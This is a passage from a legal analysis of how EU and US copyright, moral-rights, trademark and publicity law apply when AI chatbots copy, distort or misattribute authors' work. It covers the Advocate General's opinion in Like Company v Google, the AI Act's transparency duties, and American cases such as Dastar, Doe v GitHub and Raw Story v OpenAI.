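On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first case on generative AI to reach the CJEU. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, which they often follow but do not have to. The judges have begun deliberating (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*). *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the court had set no date for the judgment.

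Like Company runs several Hungarian news sites. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that one of them reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a special pool 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics who doubted that the dolphins could adapt. None of this was in the article. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

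The case does not involve moral rights. At the hearing, Like Company confirmed that it did not claim copyright in the articles either. It relies on Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, which gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications. Journalists are entitled to an appropriate share of the publisher's income from this right, but Article 15 does not entitle them to a byline. The dispute is about money, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) notes that Google might have to pay fees if it loses.

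### When a chatbot's answer copies an article

The Advocate General's test, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), distinguishes an article's facts, which chatbots are free to repeat, from its wording. A chatbot may infringe the publisher's right to control copying if it gets the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. If its answers on the subject reuse the form of expression systematically in this way, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public.

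According to Rijo, paraphrasing does not automatically make an answer lawful under this test. The Advocate General also rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to chatbots using their articles when they put them online for free. But he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe Like Company's right.

The dolphin summary shows how poorly this test fits the interests of the journalist who wrote the article. The more invented material Gemini's answer contains, the less of the article's wording it reuses and the weaker the publisher's claim becomes, even though the inventions are the problem for the journalist. The user had named the website in the question, so anyone reading the answer would assume that the site had reported the pool. In Germany, a journalist whose name appeared with that answer would probably have to rely on the general personality right, because the inventions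 do not alter any protected sentence.

The test might also discourage providers from crediting publishers and journalists. Neither situation depends on whether the answer names them, so a chatbot can comply by paraphrasing the facts and naming nobody. Paraphrasing also gives a model more opportunities to get the facts wrong than quoting does. A provider could instead use short quotations with links, which seems equally safe under the test and is better for journalists.

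### Who is responsible for the answer

The Advocate General would hold the provider responsible if such uses are an inherent part of its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The Munich court reached a similar result for OpenAI, but relied on the company's choice of training data and its responsibility for the model's design. A careful provider has a better chance of avoiding responsibility under the Advocate General's test. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), the Advocate General thought that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures.

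National courts could borrow this formula for moral rights claims, although EU law does not oblige them to. For song lyrics, appropriate measures might include checking the answer against a reliable copy or declining to print the lyrics. Providers could not easily claim to be surprised by the risk. Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, writes that a judge asked Google at the hearing whether it acknowledged the risk of memorisation. Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence the model had reproduced specific articles.

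### Training and the power to refuse

The Hungarian court had also asked about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the CJEU not to answer, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training at length and concluded that the mining exception generally permits it, but warned that some of his views on training were provisional.

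He also considered the rule that copyright exceptions must not unreasonably prejudice rightholders' legitimate interests, and found that it did not change his reading. An author could try to argue that losing her name in training unreasonably prejudices those interests. The CJEU recognised a partly personal interest in *Deckmyn*, the parody case. But recital 19 makes it unlikely that the court would use a general limit on exceptions to economic rights to create a right to credit.

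According to Cornelißen, the Advocate General set two conditions for training. Developers need lawful access, so they may not use obvious pirate sites or bypass technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs, which have to be machine-readable for online content. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may collect from a website. Terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

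An opt-out lets authors refuse, so they could use it to negotiate for credit. A poet might reserve her rights and then license her poems only to developers who promise to name her whenever a model reproduces them. How often this would work depends on the author's bargaining power.

The Advocate General believes that press publishers are in a strong position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disagrees because Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose most of its readers, while Google can take the same news from another publisher. Schrepel also found 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of which cite no source. His objection is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to an individual poet, whose work a developer can easily do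 without.

Even if the judges follow the opinion, the case will settle only part of the law. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged the court to be cautious, partly because they considered the Hungarian court's questions problematic. In Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026), law professor Eleonora Rosati, whose work the opinion cites, notes that the Advocate General warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from his opinion.

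### The AI Act's transparency duties

The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Four of its duties are relevant to authors. Two apply to companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and the other two concern marking outputs.

| Duty | Who must comply | From when | Does it name authors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | No |
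| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | No, it lists data sources |
| Machine-readable marking of outputs, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | August 2026 for new systems | No |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some texts, Article 50(4) | Professional users of such systems | August 2026 | No |

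In all four cases, a large company can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. In November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus, it proposed changing several of the Act's dates. The proposal left the dates in Article 53 unchanged but would have given providers extra time to mark the outputs of systems already on the market.

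Recitals 105 to 108 of the Act explain how the copyright rules in Article 53 should work. Developers need permission to copy protected works unless an exception applies. The duty to have a copyright policy applies to every model offered in the EU, even if the company trained it elsewhere. The Commission's AI Office checks whether providers have a policy and a summary of their training data, but it does not check the data work by work. An author who complains to the AI Office that a model was trained on her poems should therefore not expect a ruling on them.

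### What the training summary contains

IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*, written before the final rules for providers, expressed hope that the summary would let creators check whether a developer had used their works and respected their opt-outs. The Advocate General also pointed to the summary when discussing how rightholders can check on opt-outs.

The Commission's template, published in July 2025, will often disappoint authors. In it, providers give the main datasets, the types of content and a description of the websites they crawled. Large providers must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content they took from each.

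A songwriter could therefore learn that a provider crawled a big lyrics site, but not whether it copied her song. A poet who publishes on a small blog may not find the blog on the list. A novelist's name would appear only by accident, for instance if her website's address contained it.

In a non-binding resolution of March 2026 on copyright and generative AI, the European Parliament asked for far more detail, including an itemised list of the protected works used in training. Such a list would identify many authors through their works and help them prove what a developer copied, which they can rarely do now. It would not add an author's name to a stanza in a chatbot's answer.

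### The code of practice on copyright

Article 53 does not specify what a copyright policy must contain, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on copyright, drafted by a working group under the legal scholars Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) reports that several leading developers had signed by that autumn.

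Signatories promise to set out their copyright policy in a single document and put named parts of the organisation in charge of it. When crawling the web, they must respect paywalls and robots.txt, and avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They must also build "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and prohibit users from using the model to infringe copyright.

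Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version of the code has no measure against memorisation in the model itself. The code lets developers leave a lyric in the weights as long as they take suitable steps to keep it out of the answers. Four months later the Munich court held that the memorised lyric is itself an unlawful copy, so following the code would not have protected OpenAI there. The code itself states that signing it is not the same as complying with copyright law.

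The measure on outputs would help authors against some distortions. ChatGPT's version of "Es schneit", which combined the real chorus with invented verses, infringed the economic rights, so a signatory should try to prevent answers like it. But if the provider has a licence for the text, the measure does not cover an answer whose only fault is omitting the author's name.

A filter that blocks only exact copies could make distortion more common. In the memorisation study of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing a passage exactly and a 21.5 per cent chance of producing one of two altered versions. If a filter discarded every exact copy and made the system try again, the altered versions would make up about 25 per cent of the answers users see. A provider that wants to protect authors from distortion needs a filter that also catches near-copies.

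The code also requires signatories to provide a contact point and an electronic complaints procedure for "affected rightsholders" and their representatives, including collecting societies such as GEMA. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but they can ignore complaints that are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one by the same rightsholder.

Complaints must concern a breach of the code's commitments. A songwriter can use the procedure to report that a chatbot keeps printing her lyric with false verses, because the safeguards have apparently failed. If her only complaint is that the chatbot credits the song to its singer, the provider can reply that it made no commitment about names. She should probably write anyway, because her letter would make it much harder for the provider to deny that it knew about the error, which matters for damages in Germany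 and for false attribution claims in Britain.

### Whether Article 53 covers moral rights

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy that ensures compliance with "Union law on copyright and related rights". The policy has to address missing author names and distorted works only if this phrase includes moral rights.

The wording of other EU laws favours the narrow reading. Prighter's *Recital 11* reproduces a passage of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, that uses almost the same phrase and gives three directives as examples. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists the same three as the most relevant. None of them gives authors a moral right, and one expressly excludes moral rights from its scope. Article 1 of Directive 2019/790, in an edition by the copyright research centre CREATe, also refers to further harmonising "Union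 law applicable to copyright", which suggests a shared body of EU rules rather than 27 national ones.

Under the broad reading, the Commission could fine a company because its policy neglected the perpetual moral right of a French poet's heirs, even though the EU has repeatedly declined to legislate on moral rights. The legislator would probably have mentioned such a change if it had wanted one, which also supports the narrow reading.

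The broad reading has a better legal basis than this suggests. Both lists of directives are explicitly incomplete, since one begins with "including" and the other covers only the "most relevant" laws. The EU has also joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty, and treaties that the EU concludes become part of EU law. That treaty requires its members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the Berne Convention, which include Article 6bis. On this argument, Union law on copyright already contains the Berne minimum on moral rights.

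Recital 19 is the main obstacle to the broader reading. Under it, authors should exercise their moral rights according to national law as well as these treaties, which seems to leave the member states to carry out the obligation. The CJEU has also refused to let private parties rely directly on comparable treaties, including the WTO agreement on intellectual property. The narrow reading is therefore stronger for moral rights in general.

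Some rules on credit are EU law on either reading. The same directive requires a provider that relies on the quotation exception to name the source and author, and bans the removal of rights information. A complete policy should cover both rules, but the code has no measure on either. A company could therefore meet every commitment in the code's copyright chapter without deciding when its chatbot should name an author.

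Even the broad reading would give authors less than a moral rights claim does. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy, but an author cannot use the article to demand a correction or compensation for a particular answer. Any fine would go to public funds. The broad reading would mainly help with prevention, because providers would have to consider false verses and wrong names before an author sued.

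### Marks that name a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. Some tools are exempt, such as those that only help with standard editing. Companies and other professional users must also disclose that content is artificial when they publish a deepfake or AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Obviously artistic or satirical deepfakes need only a discreet notice.

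The mark indicates that a machine produced the content but does not identify anyone whose work is in it. If ChatGPT's version of "Es schneit" carried such a mark, software would classify the whole text as artificial, although Zuckowski wrote the chorus. The mark might strengthen the impression that the chorus has no human author.

Marks are more useful against false attribution. If someone posts a generated poem under a living poet's name and the mark survives, the poet can use it as evidence that she didn't write the poem. But a mark in plain text is easily lost when people copy or rewrite the text, and a private user who posts the poem for fun has no duty to label it.

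If a European newspaper printed a reading list of invented novels like the one in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, Article 50's rule on published text might require it to disclose that AI had written the list. The exception for reviewed text would not apply if, as with the *Sun-Times* list, nobody had checked it. The newspaper could still argue that holiday reading is not a matter of public interest, so the rule does not cover it. Even if it lost that argument, Article 50 would require it only to disclose the use of AI, not to tell readers that Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*.

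The Commission has also been developing a code of practice on marking, and Demetriades mentions its proposal for a common symbol for AI-generated media. Demetriades cites studies which found that people engage less with content labelled as AI-made, so accurate labels may benefit human authors commercially. An inaccurate label could harm them. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove dust from a picture and a website then labels the picture as AI-generated, viewers may think a machine made it. She could object under French or German law that the label denies her authorship, especially if it has replaced her name.

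## What authors can use in the United States

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without passing a general moral rights statute. Congress concluded that trademark law, state laws and scattered parts of the Copyright Act already met the convention's moral rights requirements in Article 6bis. Bambauer and Woods (2024), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, find that argument unconvincing and note that even people who wanted to join the treaty strongly opposed its moral rights provisions. An American songwriter whose lyric a chatbot garbles therefore has to rely on laws written mainly for other purposes.

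### The Visual Artists Rights Act

In 1990 Congress passed the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA), which gives some artists moral rights. They can claim authorship of their work, and keep their names off works they didn't make and off distorted versions of works they did. They can also prevent intentional changes to their work that would harm their honour or reputation, and prevent the destruction of works "of recognized stature".

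The Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA) covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs taken for exhibition, and only if the work exists in a single copy or a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. It excludes books, newspapers, films, posters and electronic publications. It also excludes works made for hire, a category that covers works employees create in their jobs and some commissioned works. US law treats the employer or client as the author of a work made for hire. Artists can waive their VARA rights in writing. For works created since the Act took effect, the rights end when the artist dies. According to Bambauer and Woods, the consensus is that VARA does not meet US obligations under the Berne Convention.

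The Visual Artists Rights Act does not cover poems, lyrics or news articles. An illustrator who publishes her drawings online or in magazines is usually not covered either. Even a painter gets little from the Act, because an image generator that alters a photograph of her canvas does not change the canvas, and under the Act, reproducing a work in an excluded medium is not a distortion.

A painter might have more success with VARA's rule against using an artist's name on a work she did not create. If someone had a machine paint a generated picture on canvas and sold it as hers, the rule could apply, because the fake would itself be a painting in a single copy. An image file with her name under it is not a work of visual art under the Act, so the company that runs the image generator faces little risk from this rule.

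### Altered work under the author's name

Before VARA, authors had their greatest success with the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Section 43(a) prohibits misleading statements about where goods or services come from. In *Gilliam v American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the comedy group Monty Python used it against the network, which had cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme to make room for commercials and to remove jokes it considered offensive.

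The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for the group on two grounds. Monty Python had kept the copyright in its scripts, and the cuts probably went beyond what the network's licence allowed. The network had also broadcast a mutilated programme as Monty Python's work, which misled viewers about what the group had made. The majority doubted that a disclaimer would correct that impression, since viewers could not compare the cut version with the original. One judge disagreed, saying that the Lanham Act only required honest labelling and did not deal with artistic integrity.

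A chatbot that gives a real chorus with invented verses under the songwriter's name does something similar, and its users can't compare the versions either. But the network knew what it was cutting and sold advertising around the result. A court would also have to decide whether a name in a chatbot's answer identifies the source of a product to users, which is what trademark law is about.

### Missing names after *Dastar*

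The Supreme Court ruled out most claims of this kind in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had made a television series about the Second World War and let its copyright lapse. Dastar edited the footage and sold it on video under its own label without mentioning Fox. Fox argued that Dastar had misrepresented the origin of the videos.

The court held that the "origin" of goods means the company that produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had made the videos, so its label was accurate. The court reasoned that a broader reading of "origin" would let authors use trademark law to control works permanently, even after copyright had expired. It added that Congress had known how to create a right of attribution, as it did in VARA, and had limited that right carefully. The court also worried that companies would have to trace every contributor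 to a work, which it compared to searching for the source of the Nile. Tracing contributors would be far harder for a model trained on millions of texts.

Lower courts have since applied *Dastar* to works still in copyright. If a chatbot prints a living poet's stanza without her name, the provider can claim to be the origin of the answer. The programmers who sued GitHub over its AI coding tools also pleaded false designation of origin, and Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists it among the claims the court dismissed in May 2023.

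Bambauer and Woods think section 43(a) still covers false attribution and false claims of affiliation. This is plausible, since *Dastar* concerned a missing name. A novelist whose name appears on a book she didn't write would be claiming that buyers will be misled about her connection with it. She would still have to show that buyers know her name and that the false credit is likely to confuse them, so a well-known novelist such as Isabel Allende would have a much stronger claim than a first-time novelist.

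### Removed names and section 1202

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, is the closest US law comes to a right of attribution for text. It protects copyright management information, which includes titles, authors' names and terms of use conveyed with a work (Crouch, 2024, *Raw Story v. OpenAI*). One part prohibits supplying false information, and another prohibits removing information or distributing works from which someone has removed it.

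Plaintiffs suing under the section generally don't have to register their copyright first, as they must before suing over ordinary infringement of an American work. They can also claim 2,500 to 25,000 dollars per violation without proving any loss. If each article counts as one violation, removing the bylines from a thousand articles would cost a developer at least 2.5 million dollars.

Congress balanced this with a double knowledge requirement. The defendant must have removed the information intentionally and without permission, and must have known or had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would enable or conceal an infringement. In *Mango v BuzzFeed* (2020), a BuzzFeed journalist used a newspaper photograph and replaced the photographer's name with a law firm's. The Second Circuit held that it was enough for BuzzFeed to know that the false credit would conceal its own infringement.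 The photographer received 5,000 dollars for the credit, in addition to damages for the copying.

AI developers have a defence that BuzzFeed lacked. If training on copyrighted works is fair use, the US exception for uses that courts consider fair, then removing authors' names beforehand does not conceal an infringement. Judge Chhabria (2025) accepted this argument in a case that Richard Kadrey and other authors brought against Meta. He reasoned that a developer cannot intend to assist an infringement when it believes a use is fair and the use is in fact fair. He relied on precedents that do not bind judges in New York, because they come from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states.

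The same question is now before Judge Stein in New York in a large group of lawsuits against OpenAI. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. In November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. A ruling that training is fair use might not defeat every removal claim there, but it would make the second part of the knowledge requirement much harder to meet.

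### Names stripped before training

The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had removed bylines and titles from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. In November 2024 Judge McMahon dismissed the case for lack of standing, the constitutional requirement that anyone suing in federal court show a concrete injury. She thought the publishers' real complaint was the unpaid use of their articles.

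The Intercept, another news publisher, did better with nearly the same claim. It alleged that OpenAI had used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract the main text of a web page and leave out the byline. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), Judge Rakoff found standing because he saw the harm as similar to the property-based harms that copyright law has long recognised. He let the removal claim against OpenAI continue but dismissed a related claim that OpenAI had distributed the stripped articles. The case is now part of the group before Judge Stein.

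On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived Raw Story's case. According to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), the judges held by two votes to one that the publishers had plausibly alleged an injury, because removing the names involved making unauthorised copies of the articles. Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the names in place. The court ordered the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026) called the ruling a major victory but acknowledged that it did not decide the merits.

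Jacobs has a point, because an injury that consists of copying has nothing specifically to do with names. The majority left open whether losing the name is an injury in itself. That question matters most to journalists, because publishers usually own the copyright in their reporters' articles. Unauthorised copying therefore injures the publisher, while a reporter whose byline disappeared may have lost only her credit. No appeals court has yet held that losing credit is enough to sue an AI company.

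Removal claims have at least become fairly easy to start in New York. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed such claims by the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting against OpenAI, but rejected the one by *The New York Times*. In December 2025 Judge Stein also allowed one by the publisher Ziff Davis. In all of these rulings, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the plaintiffs whose claims were allowed still have to prove them.

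### Names missing from outputs

The programmers in *Doe v GitHub* had published code under open-source licences, which usually let anyone reuse the code as long as copies include the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot, an AI tool trained on their code, sometimes reproduced it "essentially verbatim" without that information.

Judge Tigar dismissed the section 1202 claim in 2024 because he read the section as covering only identical copies, and the programmers had not plausibly alleged any (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The word "identical" does not appear in section 1202. Judges who require an identical copy want to keep every dispute over a similar work from becoming a dispute about removed names, which is sensible for human authors who borrow from each other. But when a model does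 the copying, the rule benefits the provider whenever the model makes mistakes in the text. In the measurements for *The Great Gatsby*, altered copies were more likely than exact ones, so the requirement would exclude most of that model's recognisable copies of the passage.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026) wrote that the programmers had standing because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But he found that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot creates a new work that never had the name, rather than taking the name off an existing copy. On this reasoning, a model that outputs a poem word for word without the poet's name does not seem to have removed the name.

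Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as the defeat of an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The ruling fits the word "remove", but it fits less well with what readers see, since a poem without its author's name looks the same whether someone deleted the name or a model never generated it.

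The programmers also argued that the companies had removed names from the code before training. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider that argument because they had raised it too late, so the question remains open in California. An author might argue that the developer stripped the byline before training and then knowingly distributed the nameless text through the chatbot. She would have to persuade a court that the output is a copy of the stripped text, and she would also need evidence of distribution, as Judge Rakoff's partial dismissal shows.

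Unlike European moral rights, section 1202 currently gives authors a better claim over the cleaning of training data than over the chatbot's answer.

### Wrong names

A songwriter might prefer to rely on the rule against false copyright management information when a chatbot credits her song to the singer. This rule is harder to satisfy than the one on removal, because the provider must know that the credit is false and must intend it to enable or conceal an infringement. A hallucinated credit will hardly ever meet this test, because nobody at the company knew of it. The songwriter could inform the company by letter, but she would still have to prove intent.

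The rule is even less useful against an invented book such as *Tidewater Dreams*, because no one has copied Allende's work and so the false credit doesn't conceal any infringement.

### Newspapers and invented articles

Trademark law has given news publishers a better way to challenge false attribution. In *Dow Jones v Perplexity*, filed in October 2024, the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* complained that an AI search engine put their names on text they had never published. In one example, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article word for word and then added five that were not in it. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that ruling concerned jurisdiction, not the trademark claim.

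In *Advance Local v Cohere*, fourteen publishers sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025. They alleged that its model had produced an article under *The Guardian*'s name that confused the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia. Cohere asked Judge McMahon to dismiss the trademark claims. She refused in November 2025, finding it plausible that readers would be misled about where such articles came from.

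Owners of famous marks can also sue for dilution, which means weakening or tarnishing a mark, even if nobody is confused. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, made this claim against OpenAI. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reports that Judge Stein let the claim continue where ChatGPT had used Ziff Davis's marks on text that did not contain Ziff Davis's content.

These claims avoid the problem in *Dastar* because the newspaper is complaining about its own name on somebody else's product. Trademark law also suits newspapers well because they sell a steady stream of articles under one registered name. Readers rely on that name when they decide what to believe, and an invented article damages that reliance.

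Novelists seldom have a registered trademark. The US trademark office normally refuses to register the title of a single book, and registers an author's name only in limited circumstances, such as when the name identifies a series. A dilution claim requires a mark that the general public across the United States recognises, which rules out nearly all novelists and songwriters. In August 2023 the writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that she believed were AI-generated. Amazon asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark. She had not, and Amazon removed the books only after she made the dispute public.

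Trademark law also does little for the reporter. If a chatbot puts her byline on an invented article, the newspaper can bring a trademark claim over its masthead, but she cannot.

### Grammarly and the right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the use of their name, image or likeness, usually for financial gain. Thirty-eight states have some version of it, according to Bambauer and Woods. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that this right concerns whether a company used someone's identity, while copyright concerns whether it copied their creative work. An author can therefore rely on the right of publicity even when none of her work appears in the output.

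A lawsuit over the writing tool Grammarly is testing this. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* describes the tool's Expert Review feature, which offered paying users AI-generated feedback "inspired by" named experts, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of the people listed appears to have given permission. On 11 March 2026, the journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, under New York and California law. She hopes to represent hundreds of others. According to Top Class Actions (2026), she alleges that the company used the experts' published work to produce advice that they "did not give".

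Julia Angwin wrote in her newsletter that the tool had suggested putting made-up material into a news article, and that she was outraged to have her name on such advice. Grammarly withdrew the feature but said it would fight the lawsuit.

This complaint closely resembles one of false attribution, and the right of publicity suits it better than section 1202 does, because Angwin does not have to show that Grammarly copied a sentence of hers or concealed an infringement. Grammarly told users in a disclaimer, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, that the references to experts did not indicate any endorsement. The disclaimer would help the company against a claim that users were confused, but it is a weaker defence to a claim that Angwin never consented.

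The claim is strong because Grammarly chose the names and made them part of a paid product. But a chatbot that wrongly names a songwriter in answer to a question has not used her name to sell anything in particular. The provider could also argue that it was supplying information, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. In an essay quoted by FlowingData (2026), Angwin points out that some states protect people only against use in advertising and some protect only celebrities, and she calls for a federal law.

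### Copyright ownership and contracts

Authors who have kept their copyright can use their economic right to control adaptations as a substitute for the right of integrity. In 2022 a Texas church performed the musical *Hamilton* without a licence and rewrote parts of it to add Christian themes and anti-LGBTQ comments. Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the musical, made the church pay damages, apologise and end the performances. Bambauer and Woods cite this as an example of economic rights serving the purpose of moral rights. Miranda could object because he had rights in the musical, while a screenwriter who works for hire could not.

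Contracts can provide a right to be named. The programmers who sued GitHub lost their section 1202 claim, but their two claims for breach of contract, based on the conditions in their open-source licences, survived the dismissals. A poet who publishes under a licence that requires credit could try the same argument, although a provider will reply that it never agreed to the licence, or that it doesn't need one if training is fair use. Unions have also won some protection for credit and for control over the work, in the screenwriters' and actors' agreements that ended the 2023 Hollywood strikes. Those agreements don't bind OpenAI, because it isn't one of the producers that signed them.

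### Whether Congress will create moral rights for AI

Bambauer and Woods predict that bills giving artists control over attribution and integrity in AI-generated works will almost certainly fail. They base this on how Congress and the courts have behaved for decades. In 1988 Congress required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films, including colourised ones, with a notice that the director and writers had not taken part. It repealed the rule four years later, although the Register of Copyrights had recommended stronger moral rights for films. In 2005 it passed the Family Movie Act, which protects technology that skips offensive scenes during home viewing, whether or not the director approves.

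Bambauer and Woods find the same attitude in rules about authorship, including the work-made-for-hire rule. In *Aalmuhammed v Lee* (2000), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a consultant had written some dialogue for the film *Malcolm X* but refused to treat him as a co-author, largely because it was looking for a single person in control. Courts say they fear that films would become unmanageable if many contributors held rights. Bambauer and Woods answer that Britain and France separate authorship from ownership and still produce films.

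The best reply is that this history mostly reflects who opposed moral rights. A director's right to object to cuts restricts the studio that owns the film, so studios fought it. AI imitations, by contrast, harm studios and record labels as well as artists. When a fake song with the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd spread in 2023, their label, Universal, got it removed. Bambauer and Woods also report evidence against their own prediction. In 1999 the recording industry quietly got sound recordings added to the list of works made for hire, but Congress reversed the change after performers protested.

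Lawmakers have acted on AI imitations that they could treat as theft or abuse. Tennessee extended its publicity law to cover voices in 2024, and in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill, takes the same approach to unauthorised digital replicas.

This reply works for voices and faces but does little for writers. The NO FAKES Act concerns a person's voice and visual likeness, so it would not cover an invented poem under a poet's name. A duty to credit authors in generated text, or a right to object to altered lyrics, would again restrict the companies that own or license the works, and earlier opponents would have the same reasons to resist. Bambauer and Woods are probably correct about those two rights. They advise arguing from economic incentives rather than from the author's personality,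 and asking for a small change to the Lanham Act. An amendment stating that section 43(a) covers authorship would undo much of *Dastar* without using the words "moral rights".

### The Munich answers under US law

The answers in *GEMA v OpenAI* mixed real German lyrics with invented verses and sometimes credited the wrong people. They would lead to the following results in an American court.

| Claim | Likely result for the Munich answers |
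|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Good prospects, but only for whoever owns the rights, and subject to fair use |
| VARA | Fails, because lyrics are not visual art |
| Lanham Act, song credited to the band | Probably fails under *Dastar* |
| Lanham Act, invented verses under the lyricist's name | Weak, although *Gilliam* offers some support |
| Section 1202, name missing from the answer | Fails in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere |
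| Section 1202, name removed before training | Possible, if the claimant can prove removal and knowledge |
| Section 1202, false credit | Fails unless OpenAI knew and intended to assist infringement |
| Trademark dilution | Fails unless the lyricist's name is a nationally famous mark |
| Right of publicity | Probably fails, because the name answered a question and sold nothing |

Rolf Zuckowski's publisher could sue over the chorus of "Es schneit", and fair use would be a difficult defence for an answer that gives users the lyrics they asked for. Zuckowski himself would have almost no remedy for the invented verses. The lyricists of "36 Grad", which ChatGPT credited to the band, could sue over their missing names only if they could show that OpenAI had removed those names from the pages it used for training.

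In a similar case in California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over lyrics, partly under section 1202. The day after the *GitHub* ruling, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the ruling supported dismissing the section 1202 claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). On 21 October, she was due to hear both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. The ruling should help Anthropic more against a complaint that names are missing from Claude's answers than against a complaint that the company removed them before training.

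Claims in the United States would therefore rest mainly on economic rights, as in the Munich case. But if OpenAI bought a licence, the German lyricists could still rely on section 14, while an American songwriter would depend on any terms about changes and credit in her contract with her publisher.

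## Technical methods for tracing and crediting sources

A provider that wants to credit the people behind an answer, or has promised to in a licence, must first find out whose work the answer contains. Engineers use "attribution" for four tasks. A chatbot can cite a document it fetched for the question. Search software can compare the finished answer with the training text. Statistical methods, known as training data attribution, can estimate which training examples influenced the answer. A provider can also mark a file to show which tool made it.

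These tasks give very different results for an answer like ChatGPT's "Es schneit", which combined the song's real chorus with invented verses. A citation would point to a web page, and a text search would find the chorus. An influence estimate would rank a huge number of training texts, most of them by people other than the songwriter, and an origin mark would identify ChatGPT as the source.

### Citing a retrieved document

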